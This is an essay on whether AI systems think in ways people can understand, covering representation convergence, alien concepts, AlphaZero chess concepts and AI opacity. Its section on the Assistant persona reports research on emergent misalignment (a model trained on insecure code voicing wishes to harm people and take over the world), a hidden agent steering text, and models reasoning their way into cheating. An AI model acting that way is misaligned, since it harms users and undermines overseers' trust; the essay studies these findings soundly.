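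Language models are trained mainly to predict human writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example of what this involves, a story completed by an early-stage version of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing that he wants it himself, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. To continue such a story plausibly, a network has to keep track of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. Predicting human writing well therefore requires representing human beliefs and motives.

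A language model inherits something from human evolution and upbringing through what people have written, which weakens the premise that human and machine minds form in ways that have little in common. However, predicting people doesn't require resembling them. A poker player can learn to read an opponent's nerves without getting nervous, and a network might predict human writing by methods that no person uses. The argument that a different origin makes a different kind of mind also regains some force when developers add training that rewards results, whether or not a person would have reached them the same way.

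### Minsky's argument for common ideas

Minds with no shared history might still be much alike. Minsky (1985), one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* that people could converse with willing aliens because both would think in similar ways. He noted that every mind has limited time, space and materials. He thought a mind could not manage space and materials well without the concept of a thing, or manage its time without the concept of a goal.

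His case for dividing the world into things relies on a calculation. A scene with 50 features has about a quadrillion subsets of features. A creature that took in each scene as an undivided whole would almost never meet the same one twice, so it could not learn from experience. If it divided scenes into objects, it could recognise a tree or an enemy in a new place.

Minsky also proposed a *sparseness principle*, that some ideas have no near alternatives because anything that resembles them is either identical to them or vastly more complicated. He and his student Daniel Bobrow had tested something like this on Turing machines, abstract computers that each follow a finite set of rules. They listed the possible sets of rules, starting with the smallest, and examined the first few thousand machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most soon repeated the same steps forever. The few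 that did anything interesting all lengthened a string of symbols by one symbol, again and again. Minsky saw this counting as the beginning of arithmetic, and argued that a mind searching through simple processes would find arithmetic long before any alternative.

He added that nobody can change arithmetic only slightly. If 139 and 145 were the same number, subtracting 139 from both would give 0 = 6, and then 4 + 5 would equal 3. Mathematicians use such systems, but they don't work for counting sheep.

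Minsky called his arguments "very weak" and allowed that they might apply only to minds still concerned with survival and control of the physical world. He also allowed that sparseness must fail for complicated ideas, which can vary in all sorts of ways. He therefore gives more reason to expect agreement with aliens about counting and trade than about jokes or grief. In another essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky parodies the belief that intelligent aliens must resemble us by arguing that they would need two legs with one knee each. He is right that people easily mistake their own way of doing something for the only way. Minsky can answer this objection for counting, because he examined some of the alternatives, but he had no comparable experiment for goals or causes.

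Training a modern network adjusts an enormous number of weights together, and doesn't work through programs from the simplest upwards either. A network of that size may have room for clumsy methods that wouldn't fit in a small brain. Researchers can test whether networks nevertheless arrive at common ideas.

### How alike networks become

In 2024, Huh and colleagues found that as neural networks grow, their representations become more similar, even if one network works with pictures and another with text. They proposed that the networks were converging on a shared statistical model of reality, an idea they called the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*.

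Researchers measure such similarity by giving two networks matching inputs, such as photographs for one and their captions for the other, and comparing the activations. A global measure compares how the two networks arrange the whole set of inputs. A local measure takes the photographs that one network places nearest to a given photograph and counts how many of their captions the other network places nearest to that photograph's caption.

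Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that size alone can raise the scores. Many global measures build on a quantity that should ideally be zero when two representations are unrelated. For unrelated random representations of a simple kind, Gröger and colleagues proved that its average is instead

d₁ × d₂ / (n − 1)

where *n* is the number of matched inputs and *d₁* and *d₂* are the widths of the representations, meaning how many numbers each contains. Wider networks can therefore look more alike by chance. For a local measure that counts the *k* nearest neighbours, the chance overlap is only *k*/(*n* − 1), whatever the width. With 1,001 inputs and ten neighbours, that is 1%.

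Deeper networks also have more opportunities to match by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks of 12 layers allow 144 comparisons, and two of 48 layers allow 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by repeatedly shuffling the captions among the photographs and recalculating the score. They count a real score as zero unless it exceeds a threshold set by the shuffled scores. When the reported score is the best of many layer comparisons, they repeat the whole search on the shuffled pairs.

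After this correction, the convergence in the global measures largely disappeared. The networks still showed significant agreement in which items were neighbours, even between pictures and text, but not in how far apart those neighbours were. Two networks might both place beagles next to foxhounds, for example, but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues named the surviving claim the *Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis*, because Aristotle wrote about relations.

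This gives Minsky only a little support. The networks in such comparisons are not independent in the way that people and visitors from space would be, since people took the photographs and wrote the captions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that agreement about local relations useful for a task doesn't show that the networks have found a single structure of reality. Pierucci and colleagues also note that two networks could converge on a distinction that people lack.

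### Comparing networks with people

Direct comparisons with people tell us more about intelligibility. Du, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models*, asked models which of three objects was the odd one out. They collected 4.7 million choices about 1,854 objects and found 66 dimensions that the models seemed to use to compare the objects. People could interpret these dimensions, and the objects fell into clusters much like those in human judgements. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in regions of the human brain that respond to bodies, faces and places.

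In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) analysed similar choices made by people and by an image-recognition network. The network relied much more on how things look, while people relied more on what things are. Many of the dimensions underlying the network's choices seemed easy to interpret, but they differed substantially from the human ones when compared directly. A label that fits most of the examples a researcher looks at may therefore not match what the network is responding to.

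Training material affects the resemblance too. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) varied the size of vision networks, the length of their training and the kind of pictures they were trained on, then compared the networks with recordings from human brains. The largest networks resembled the brain most when trained on the sort of pictures people usually see. Two networks produced by the same procedure can therefore differ in how much they resemble us, which counts against treating origin as a single fact about a machine. The size of the resemblance is less certain. Gröger and colleagues cite earlier work in which the choice of measure changed which models looked most like the brain.

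### The Assistant and what may lie behind it

An odd-one-out test shows how a machine groups objects, but people who call machines alien often worry more about their motives. Marks and colleagues offer a way to understand these motives in human terms. According to their *persona selection model*, a network that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and robots. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users mostly deal with. It makes sense to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as it does to Linda and David, even though it may be a mistake to attribute them to the network.

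Some of their evidence comes from training that had surprising effects. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code in reply to simple requests, and it began to express desires to harm people and take over the world. Marks and colleagues explain this by asking what sort of character would slip security flaws into someone's program. A malicious character might, so training on the flawed code makes the Assistant more malicious. The explanation also fits what happened when other researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code. The same training no longer made the model broadly malicious, presumably because a helpful character would also write insecure code if asked.

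Models also sometimes behave as if they were playing a human being. A Claude model that ran a vending-machine business told a customer it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Certain patterns are active inside the network when a person in a text is being sarcastic, and the Assistant becomes sarcastic if researchers add those patterns to its activations.

On the rival view, an underlying agent merely plays the Assistant. Defenders of this view picture the network as a *shoggoth*, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories, wearing a friendly mask. The view at the opposite extreme is that the network has no aims and is like an operating system running a simulation in which the Assistant lives. Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete their model is.

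Some of the evidence for the Assistant doesn't count against the shoggoth. A good actor who switched to playing a villain would also behave badly in many unrelated ways. To tell the views apart, researchers need situations in which a hidden agent would want something that its character doesn't. They could have the same network write for many different characters, such as a rival company's chatbot or a Victorian botanist, and check whether events keep turning out in a way that none of the characters has reason to favour. A mere simulator should produce no such pattern beyond the regularities it learned from its training texts.

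*Clement Dumas's Shortform* discusses an experiment, reported by Marks and colleagues, that shows how hard the interpretation could be. Claude seems, on one reading, to steer a text towards an outcome it prefers, even in passages the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. Dumas suggests that the Assistant character may be influencing the underlying model, though the steering might also look like the work of a hidden agent behind the character. Researchers could test this by retraining the Assistant to have different preferences. If the steering changed in the same way, the preferences were probably the Assistant's, whereas a preference that survived every change of character would suggest another source. Researchers could also look for an internal pattern that represents a goal and affects the output whichever character is speaking. Failing to find one would not rule out a hidden agent,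 especially if its goal involved an alien concept.

Pachocki doubts that a well-chosen character survives enough further training. He writes that a model pushed to achieve very hard objectives can learn to bend its decent-seeming thoughts to suit the goal. A reply on the forum LessWrong, *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us* (2026), objects that shaping a model's character can create something new, not merely select from what was there, and that all known minds are prone to motivated reasoning. Because people often reason this way, an assistant that talks itself into cheating may be dangerous, but we can interpret it quite easily. It would be stronger evidence against the persona selection model if further training led to behaviour that would make no sense for any character, good or bad.

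### Minds that are partly like ours

The choice between a digital human and an alien may also be too crude. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) took up Sloman's idea and considered AI systems that might have some aspects of consciousness without others that accompany them in people. He had earlier charted beings by how human-like they are and how capable of consciousness, in *Conscious Exotica* (2016), which leaves room for conscious beings very unlike us. A machine can also be like people in some ways and unlike them in others in matters unrelated to consciousness.

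*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to illustrate a difference between people and language models. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A language model can give equally sensible answers without having settled on any object. If the other player gives up, the model names something that fits its answers, such as a teapot. If the software generates that reply again, the model may say "kettle", which fits equally well. A reasoning model can avoid this by writing down an object in its chain of thought before the game starts. Without such a note, someone who treated the model as a human player could understand every answer and still be wrong to think that it had a teapot in mind all along.

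## Concepts that machines use and people lack

In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On its 37th move in the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, which most professionals thought gave away too much territory. The move astonished Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win the game and the match. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) suspect that AlphaGo had recognised a general pattern that people had not thought of, and say that nobody yet understands what it was.

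A single brilliant chess move can't show that a machine has a concept people lack. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) points out that a machine may outplay people through sheer calculation, through new reasoning with ideas people already have, or through knowledge people lack. A program that calculates far enough could find a brilliant move using only ideas from a beginner's chess book. Evidence that a machine has a concept has to come from something that recurs in many positions.

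### Missing words and missing concepts

Sometimes people lack only a word. Russian speakers must use different words for lighter and darker blue, while English speakers can call both "blue". But an English speaker can easily tell a pale blue shirt from a navy one, and will understand the Russian words as soon as someone explains them.

In other cases people lack the concept but could acquire it. A medical student sees grey smudges on a chest X-ray where a radiologist sees early pneumonia. After a few years of studying X-rays with someone who knows the answers, the student sees it too. A concept is alien only if no amount of teaching would help, as the concept of an electron is to McGinn's monkeys.

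It is hard to tell these cases apart when a machine has the concept, because in all of them people start out unable to say what the machine is distinguishing. The notation in this field doesn't help. Pierucci and colleagues write M for the set of distinctions that a particular model represents and uses, and H for the part of M that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. What remains is

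X = M − H

and they call its members *xeno-representations*. Schut and colleagues also write M − H, but they mean what machines know and people don't know yet, and they set out to move some of it into H by teaching it. Hewitt and colleagues describe the results of that teaching as "alien, but learnable", which is a looser sense of "alien".

The contents of X depend on what "available" means. If the available concepts are those that people have now, a good teacher could remove much of X by teaching people the concepts in it. If they are all the concepts that people could ever acquire, X contains only alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues seem to mean something like the second when they imagine a model that reports everything it can about a distinction and still can't convey it to us.

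Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture, on the contrary, that people can understand the algorithms by which neural networks succeed on new cases. They call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* and argue that research into the mechanisms of networks would be hopeless if it were false. A concept that people could not understand, if it were central to such an algorithm, would be a counterexample.

### The counting argument

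Pierucci and colleagues argue mathematically that there could be many xeno-representations. At each point in its processing, a network's activations specify its internal state. Mathematically, a property of these states is the set of possible states that have it.

Suppose a network has three units, each either on or off. It has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible states, from 000 to 111. A property can include or exclude each state, so there are 2⁸ = 256 properties. The property that the first unit is on is the set 100, 101, 110 and 111. The property that an odd number of units are on is the set 001, 010, 100 and 111. The set 000, 011 and 100 is also a property, though it is hard to describe except by listing its members. With ten units there are 1,024 states, and the number of properties has 309 digits.

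For the main argument, Pierucci and colleagues treat activations as numbers that can vary continuously, which gives the network infinitely many states. They then reason as follows:

1. Every description, whether in words, formulas or computer code, is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet.
2. All such strings fit on one endless list, for example with the shortest first and each length in alphabetical order.
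3. Each string describes at most one property, so the describable properties fit on a list too.
4. No list contains every property of an infinite set of states.
5. So some properties have no description.

The fourth step is a theorem of the mathematician Georg Cantor. It holds because, given any list of properties and an endless sequence of different states, we can define a new property that includes the first state exactly when the first property on the list excludes it, the second state exactly when the second property excludes it, and so on. The new property disagrees with every property on the list about at least one state, so it isn't on the list.

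This procedure doesn't give the language a description of the new property, because the procedure relies on a record of which property each string describes, and a language can't express that record about itself without contradiction. A richer language could describe the new property, but there would be others it couldn't describe.

The numbers in a real network have limited precision, so it has finitely many states and the conclusion is weaker. Every property then has a description, because someone could in principle list the states that have it. But even for a network with only 40 on-off units, the list for a typical property would have about 550 billion entries, which is too long for any scientist to use.

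None of this shows that any network has an alien concept, because the same argument applies to bathwater. Its molecules can be arranged in a vast number of ways, and no one could describe some properties of those arrangements, but the water doesn't use them for anything. Pierucci and colleagues accept the general point. They say that most properties are arbitrary divisions of the states, and that a representation must also track something and take part in the computation. They add that only experiments can show whether trained models have representations that people can't interpret.

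The infinite version of the argument doesn't affect anything that such experiments could find. If researchers locate a distinction in a network, they can describe it with a formula, for instance as the set of states in which a certain weighted sum of activations exceeds 3. Pierucci and colleagues count such formulas as descriptions, so any xeno-representation that someone finds will be describable. People will be able to read the description but not understand it, just as Lucie could see every step in the calculation of her credit score without knowing what the steps meant.

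The finite version is more relevant, because a description can be too long for anyone to grasp. But the distinctions that networks learn are not typical of the properties it counts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a network can handle new cases only by exploiting some regularity in the old ones, and that any regularity allows a description shorter than a list of the data. A property that can only be listed is useless for new cases, so training does not favor it. Some distinctions that are regular enough for a network with billions of weights to learn might still be too complicated for a person.

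### Searching for something nobody can name

If networks have so much room for strange distinctions, it is surprising that researchers keep finding familiar ones, such as sentiment, refusal and geographical location. Pierucci and colleagues compare this with the physicist Enrico Fermi's puzzle about why we see no sign of extraterrestrials in such a large universe. They think researchers find familiar features mostly because of the methods they use. To train a *probe*, a simple program that reads a feature from a network's activations, researchers first have to label examples of it. A method called Network Dissection compares parts of a network with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours. Even when a method finds patterns without labels, researchers usually judge it by whether they can name the results. Methods that translate activations into English can describe them only in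 English.

A birdwatcher who records only the species on a printed checklist will never report a new one, so her records are not evidence either way about whether the wood contains new species.

Researchers can also misinterpret a failure to find human concepts in a machine. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for human chess concepts, such as control of the centre, in a network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect the concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. They concluded that the deeper layers drift towards "alien representations". The drop shows that human concepts are harder to detect in the deeper layers, but those layers might still hold them in a form that the methods missed. A low score for a human concept also doesn't identify any other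 concept that has replaced it.

Pierucci and colleagues propose to start from the model instead. They imagine, for example, a pattern of activity that appears when a character in a dialogue makes a deceptive promise, when a piece of music avoids the chord it was leading up to, and when a late step in a computer program changes the result. Researchers would first check that they could find the pattern again in new material. They would then strengthen or remove it and compare the effect on the model's behaviour with that of random changes of the same size, since any disturbance may alter the output. They would also fix their predictions in advance and test them on fresh data, because searching through enough patterns will turn up some striking coincidences.

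The researchers would only then ask what the pattern means. "Broken expectations" fits all three cases, but the pattern might occur with some broken expectations and not others. It would be a candidate xeno-representation if the pattern and its effects stayed the same while every label fitted badly or different methods kept producing different labels. Davidson's interpreter, who had only a speaker's behaviour to go on, would have had nothing to interpret here, but these researchers could at least show that the pattern has effects.

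The last step can't distinguish an alien concept from one that people have yet to learn. If medical students in their first week had to name what a radiologist sees, their labels would also be poor and inconsistent. To find out, somebody has to try teaching people the concept.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tried this with chess, which suits the purpose because people have recorded their knowledge of it for centuries and machines now play it much better than people do. They studied AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) had already found many human chess concepts in its network, and Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people don't have. They published a first version in 2023, as *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, and the journal version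 in 2025.

To choose a move, AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations, and the search leaves a record of the line it preferred and the lines it rejected. Schut and colleagues assumed that a preferred line often contains more of some concept, such as active pieces, than a rejected one. (Sometimes it contains less, because the plan is to avoid something.) They represented a concept as a list of numbers, *v*, with one number for each activation in a layer of the network. Multiplying each activation by its number and adding up the results gives a score for a position. They looked for a *v* that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

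v · z⁺ > v · z⁻

Here *z⁺* stands for the activations at a given step of the preferred line and *z⁻* for those at the same step of a rejected line. Many lists of numbers meet this condition. Schut and colleagues chose the one with the smallest total, ignoring minus signs. This tends to make most of the numbers zero, which keeps the concept simple.

"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" compares the activations that AlphaZero's own games produce with those that grandmasters' games produce, to decide which layers to search for concepts. It uses the number of independent directions in which the activations vary as a rough stand-in for the number of concepts. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games gave 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games gave 7,857. In another layer, the figures were 6,771 and 6,544. The positions in AlphaZero's games were no more varied than those in grandmasters' games,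 so the extra variety seemed to come from how the network processed them.

Most of the lists of numbers that this method finds are useless or familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. They worked from positions in which two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version was 75 points ahead on the Elo scale for rating chess players, enough to score about 61% against the weaker one, so the difference between them was something AlphaZero had learned late. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, which chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the positions that illustrated the concept. They trained the earlier version on some of these positions and tested it on others. Versions trained on a concept improved much more than versions trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This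 test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

The last filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to reconstruct each surviving concept from directions found in human games, then from directions found in AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions always reconstructed it better. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

The human pupils were four grandmasters who had each won a world championship in classical chess, blitz or the women's competition. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

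| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The last figure may be a misprint, because the paper gives this player's improvement as 6 percentage points, which would fit 7 out of 16. All four players improved, and their combined correct answers rose from 13 to 24. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

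In one puzzle the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it to g5 instead, let Black attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to e3. This apparently wasted move drew the pawn forward, which weakened the black king's defences, and a few moves later AlphaZero could give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and stand better. The same sacrifice would have lost if the pawn had not moved. The grandmaster scored none out of four before studying this concept and two out of four afterwards. Another puzzle for the same concept involved a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, and the grandmaster called the idea "not natural".

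Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and the novelty seems to be in how and when AlphaZero combines them. One could reasonably say that the player learned a new use for old concepts, since there is no sharp line between that and learning a new concept. The grandmasters might also have learned to recognise something that neither they nor the researchers could define, as people often do with faces and accents.

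### How much four players can show

If just one player learned one concept that no person had before, people can learn some of the concepts that only machines had used. Four players are far too few to show what share of such concepts people can learn, or whether weaker players could learn any of them. Even the first conclusion requires that the players improved because they had learned the concepts.

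Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. The standard error measures how much such an average would vary by chance, and 0.12 looks too small. Scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, which implies a standard error of at least 0.3. If each of the ten scores that changed had been as likely to fall as to rise, eight or more would have risen about one time in 18. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's figures suggest.

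The players may also have improved simply because seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's solutions led them to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues consider this possibility but reply that players of this strength look for strange moves anyway. A comparison group that studied equally surprising moves with no concept in common could have tested this. The experiment with pupil networks included a roughly similar comparison, using random positions from AlphaZero's games, but the experiment with grandmasters did not. Schut and colleagues describe the result as a proof of concept, which seems fair.

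However strong its evidence, the study could not have discovered an alien concept, one that people can't learn. The grandmasters saw only concepts that another network had already learned, and any concept they learned too wasn't alien. The five concepts on which nobody improved weren't necessarily alien either, because each player had seen only four examples. Failure would be good evidence that people can't learn a concept only after much longer teaching with many able pupils.

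### New words for machine concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples, without names for the concepts. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think people and machines also need new words. Two chess players can discuss a game quickly because they share words like "fork" and "pin". New words could do the same for machine concepts that people need to learn and human concepts that machines need to learn.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that words tend to settle at a useful level of generality. A word for the exact position of the chairs around one table would hardly ever be useful, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Similarly, tracing every calculation in a network is too detailed, and only scoring its answers is too general. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's concept is the same as theirs. Researchers at OpenAI found a unit in a network whose activity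 roughly followed whether a text was positive or negative, and they called it the sentiment neuron. If they had called what it tracks "sentiment-M", readers would have been more likely to ask how it differs from sentiment.

One objection is that we don't need new words, because a long description will do. Hewitt and colleagues grant that any concept may have such a description, but they reply that life without the word "house" would be tedious and that we couldn't then form words like "houseboat". This is a good defence of new words, but only as a convenience. If every machine concept has a description that people can understand, no machine concept is alien to us.

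Another objection is that the gap will close because machines will converge on human ways of thinking as they grow. Hewitt and colleagues expect it to widen, because superhuman machines will know how to do things that people don't. People would then have more to learn from machines, but they might still be able to learn it. If they couldn't learn something, a word for it would let them refer to it but not understand it.

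They also tried to learn a machine's concept in this way. They had Gemma, a language model from Google, write several replies to each of many requests and score them. They then trained a new word, "good-M", on the difference between the replies it scored highest and lowest. When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good-M, Gemma wrote one in rich and effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good-M, it refused, saying that it couldn't provide unsafe recipes. Gemma had often given refusals its lowest scores, so the new word had captured something about how it scored replies. The effect was small, though. Gemma gave the two kinds of reply average scores of 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5.

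### How a model explains a word

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method on a larger scale in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. A language model first converts each word into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. The researchers gave a small version of Gemma a new word with its own embedding. Each training example had a question followed by a request of the form "Give me a ___ answer", with the new word in the gap, and two replies, one that showed the intended concept and an ordinary one that didn't. They adjusted only the new word's embedding to make the first reply more likely and the second less likely.

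Researchers trained a word for each of seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers. Gemma normally answered questions in about 43 sentences, while the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. On new questions, the word for single-sentence answers closed 98% of that gap. The average across all seven concepts was 92%.

Gemma could often explain what a new word meant when asked, although no training example had described its meaning. Its explanation of the word for wrong answers described replies that were incomplete, incoherent or meaningless, "like a digital shrug". A model can easily make up such explanations, so Hewitt and colleagues tested them by replacing the new word in the request with its explanation. If the explanation is right, the model should behave in much the same way. On average, the explanations closed 83% of the gap between Gemma's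 usual replies and the training examples, while the best single-word synonym for each concept closed 39%.

This check is better than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, but it tests the explanation's effect on a machine, not whether a person who reads it will understand the concept. In an early, informal trial, Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for synonyms of its single-sentence word, and one it gave was "lack". When they added "Give me a lack answer" to questions, Gemma's average reply fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its recipe for tiramisu was little more than "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, had never been trained on the new word, but the same request cut its median reply from 37 sentences to 4.

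Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms*, because they have the same effect on the machine as the new word, but people see no connection between the two. They compared "lack" with making no extra request, so some of the effect might come from putting any odd word in that position. People already know what a short answer is and are surprised only by the word that produces one, so "lack" doesn't reveal an alien concept. But a person who relied on Gemma's list of synonyms to find out what it had learned could easily be misled, even though "lack" passed the test.

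An explanation can also fail the test when the concept is simple. One of the seven words made Gemma use "like" very often, and it worked as well as the training examples did. Gemma's own explanation of the word closed only 32% of the gap, and the word's best synonym closed only 5%. A researcher who found this pattern inside the model without knowing its origin would have seen that it was stable and had reliable effects, but would have had no good label for it. By the standard of Pierucci and colleagues, it would have been a fair candidate for a xeno-representation until somebody noticed how often "like" appeared in the replies.

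## Whether people can follow a machine's reasoning

A person can recognise one pattern in a network, such as the one that made Gemma write "like" so often, without being able to follow the network's reasoning. A reply depends on billions of numbers that affect one another. Someone who understood many of the patterns separately might still not see how they led to the reply.

The usual definition of opacity comes from Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps that bear on whether the result is justified. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. If a driver can't tell why her car won't start, the problem is opaque to her but not essentially opaque, because a mechanic could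 explain it. Humphreys thought most simulations are essentially opaque to people because no person or group could reproduce so many computations.

Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that whether people can follow a machine's reasoning depends largely on which steps are relevant. We can describe a climate simulation as a short series of steps, each giving the state of the atmosphere at a later date, or as an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Scientists know the outcomes of the large steps because those appear in the output. They can't know the outcomes of all the small ones, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. Beisbart therefore suggests that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, also treats opacity as a matter of degree.

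In *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, Alvarado (2021) argues that some of the opacity of machine learning doesn't come from any limitation of the observer. If he is right, training observers better won't remove that part.

### The argument from size

*Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy 2019) argues from the nature of explanations that advanced machines are essentially opaque. This is a better argument than the one from size, discussed earlier, which claims that a human mind can't fully understand one with many more states. That claim is true only if understanding requires a separate mental state for each state of the other mind.

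Yampolskiy imagines a network that decides on mortgages using a hundred facts about each applicant. If the explanation for a refusal lists all hundred facts and all the network's weights, it is just a copy of the network. If it includes only the two most important facts, it leaves out 98 others that contributed, and the decision might have been different without them. He calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it is both completely accurate and comprehensible.

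Yampolskiy uses a result about data compression to argue that some decisions can't be explained. There are eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111, but only seven shorter strings: four with two digits, two with one, and the empty string. No method can therefore give every three-digit string a shorter string of its own. The same is true for any length *N*, because there are 2ᴺ strings of *N* digits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones. Yampolskiy applies this result to decisions by treating an explanation as a compression of the model and its data that loses nothing relevant.

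The theorem is correct, and most strings can't be shortened by much. Fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But trained networks depend on regularities, so what holds for most strings need not hold for them. The same objection applies to the counting argument for xeno-representations.

Even if the decisions could not be compressed without loss, we might still understand them. A litre of air contains about 25 billion trillion molecules, and nobody can follow them. Yet we can explain why a sealed can bursts in a fire with the ideal gas law

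P × V = n × R × T

where *P* is the pressure, *V* the volume, *n* the amount of gas, *R* a constant and *T* the temperature measured from absolute zero. If the temperature doubles while the volume stays the same, the pressure doubles, until the can gives way. Every molecule that struck the metal contributed, and the explanation mentions none of them. By Yampolskiy's standard it should be as inaccurate as the explanation that leaves out 98 facts about the applicant, but it is an excellent explanation.

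Tracking every part of a system wouldn't guarantee understanding it. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that followed every molecule in a glass of water. It would produce a huge amount of tape, and Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise temperature or turbulence in it.

But gases are an unusually easy case because their molecules are similar and the differences average out. Economies are a closer comparison, and Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, counts them among the systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. An economist can explain why a frost in Brazil raises the price of coffee without knowing what any particular shopper buys, but may not foresee a banking crisis that begins with one badly run firm.

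Single parts can matter in a network too. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked a Claude model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they replaced the pattern for Texas inside the network with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. Nobody could have predicted that from an average over the whole network. But the experiment also shows that a network can be usefully described at a level between single weights and the whole. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is a short explanation of the original answer, and the researchers had evidence that it was correct.

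Yampolskiy also claims that people couldn't understand some accurate explanations even if they had them. He predicts a barrier for any concept that requires an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored so high. IQ is a poor way to locate the barrier, because scores rank people against one another and don't measure how difficult a concept is. He is more convincing when he says that anyone could convert a network into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand, even though each branch would be easy to check. Mathematicians have argued about a similar case for half a century.

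### Proofs that people can check but not grasp

You can colour any flat map with six colours so that countries that share a border have different colours, and it isn't hard to see why. Every such map has a country with at most five neighbours. Suppose you set that country aside and colour the rest of the map. When you put it back, its neighbours use at most five colours, so one is left for it. The rest of the map also has a country with at most five neighbours, so you can repeat the argument until only a few countries remain.

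Four colours are enough too, but the proof is very different. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest of them. They drew up a list of more than 1,000 arrangements of countries, at least one of which must occur in that map. A computer then showed that each arrangement is *reducible*, meaning it can't occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no map needs five colours.

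The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not surveyable, because mathematicians could not check it by hand in any reasonable time. He therefore thought it rested partly on a computer experiment. As Beisbart recounts, Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed all the arrangements of regions in the proof, with a computer's help. If a mathematician may use paper to keep track of steps she can't remember, it is hard to see why she may not use a machine.

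Teller's reply works for checking a proof. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version in which a computer program verified every logical step, and few people now doubt the theorem. But this didn't help anyone see why four colours are enough. The four-colour proof needs a separate calculation for each of more than 1,000 arrangements, whereas a single argument shows that six colours are enough for every map. The mathematician William Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the theorem, and that mathematicians wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the result was true.

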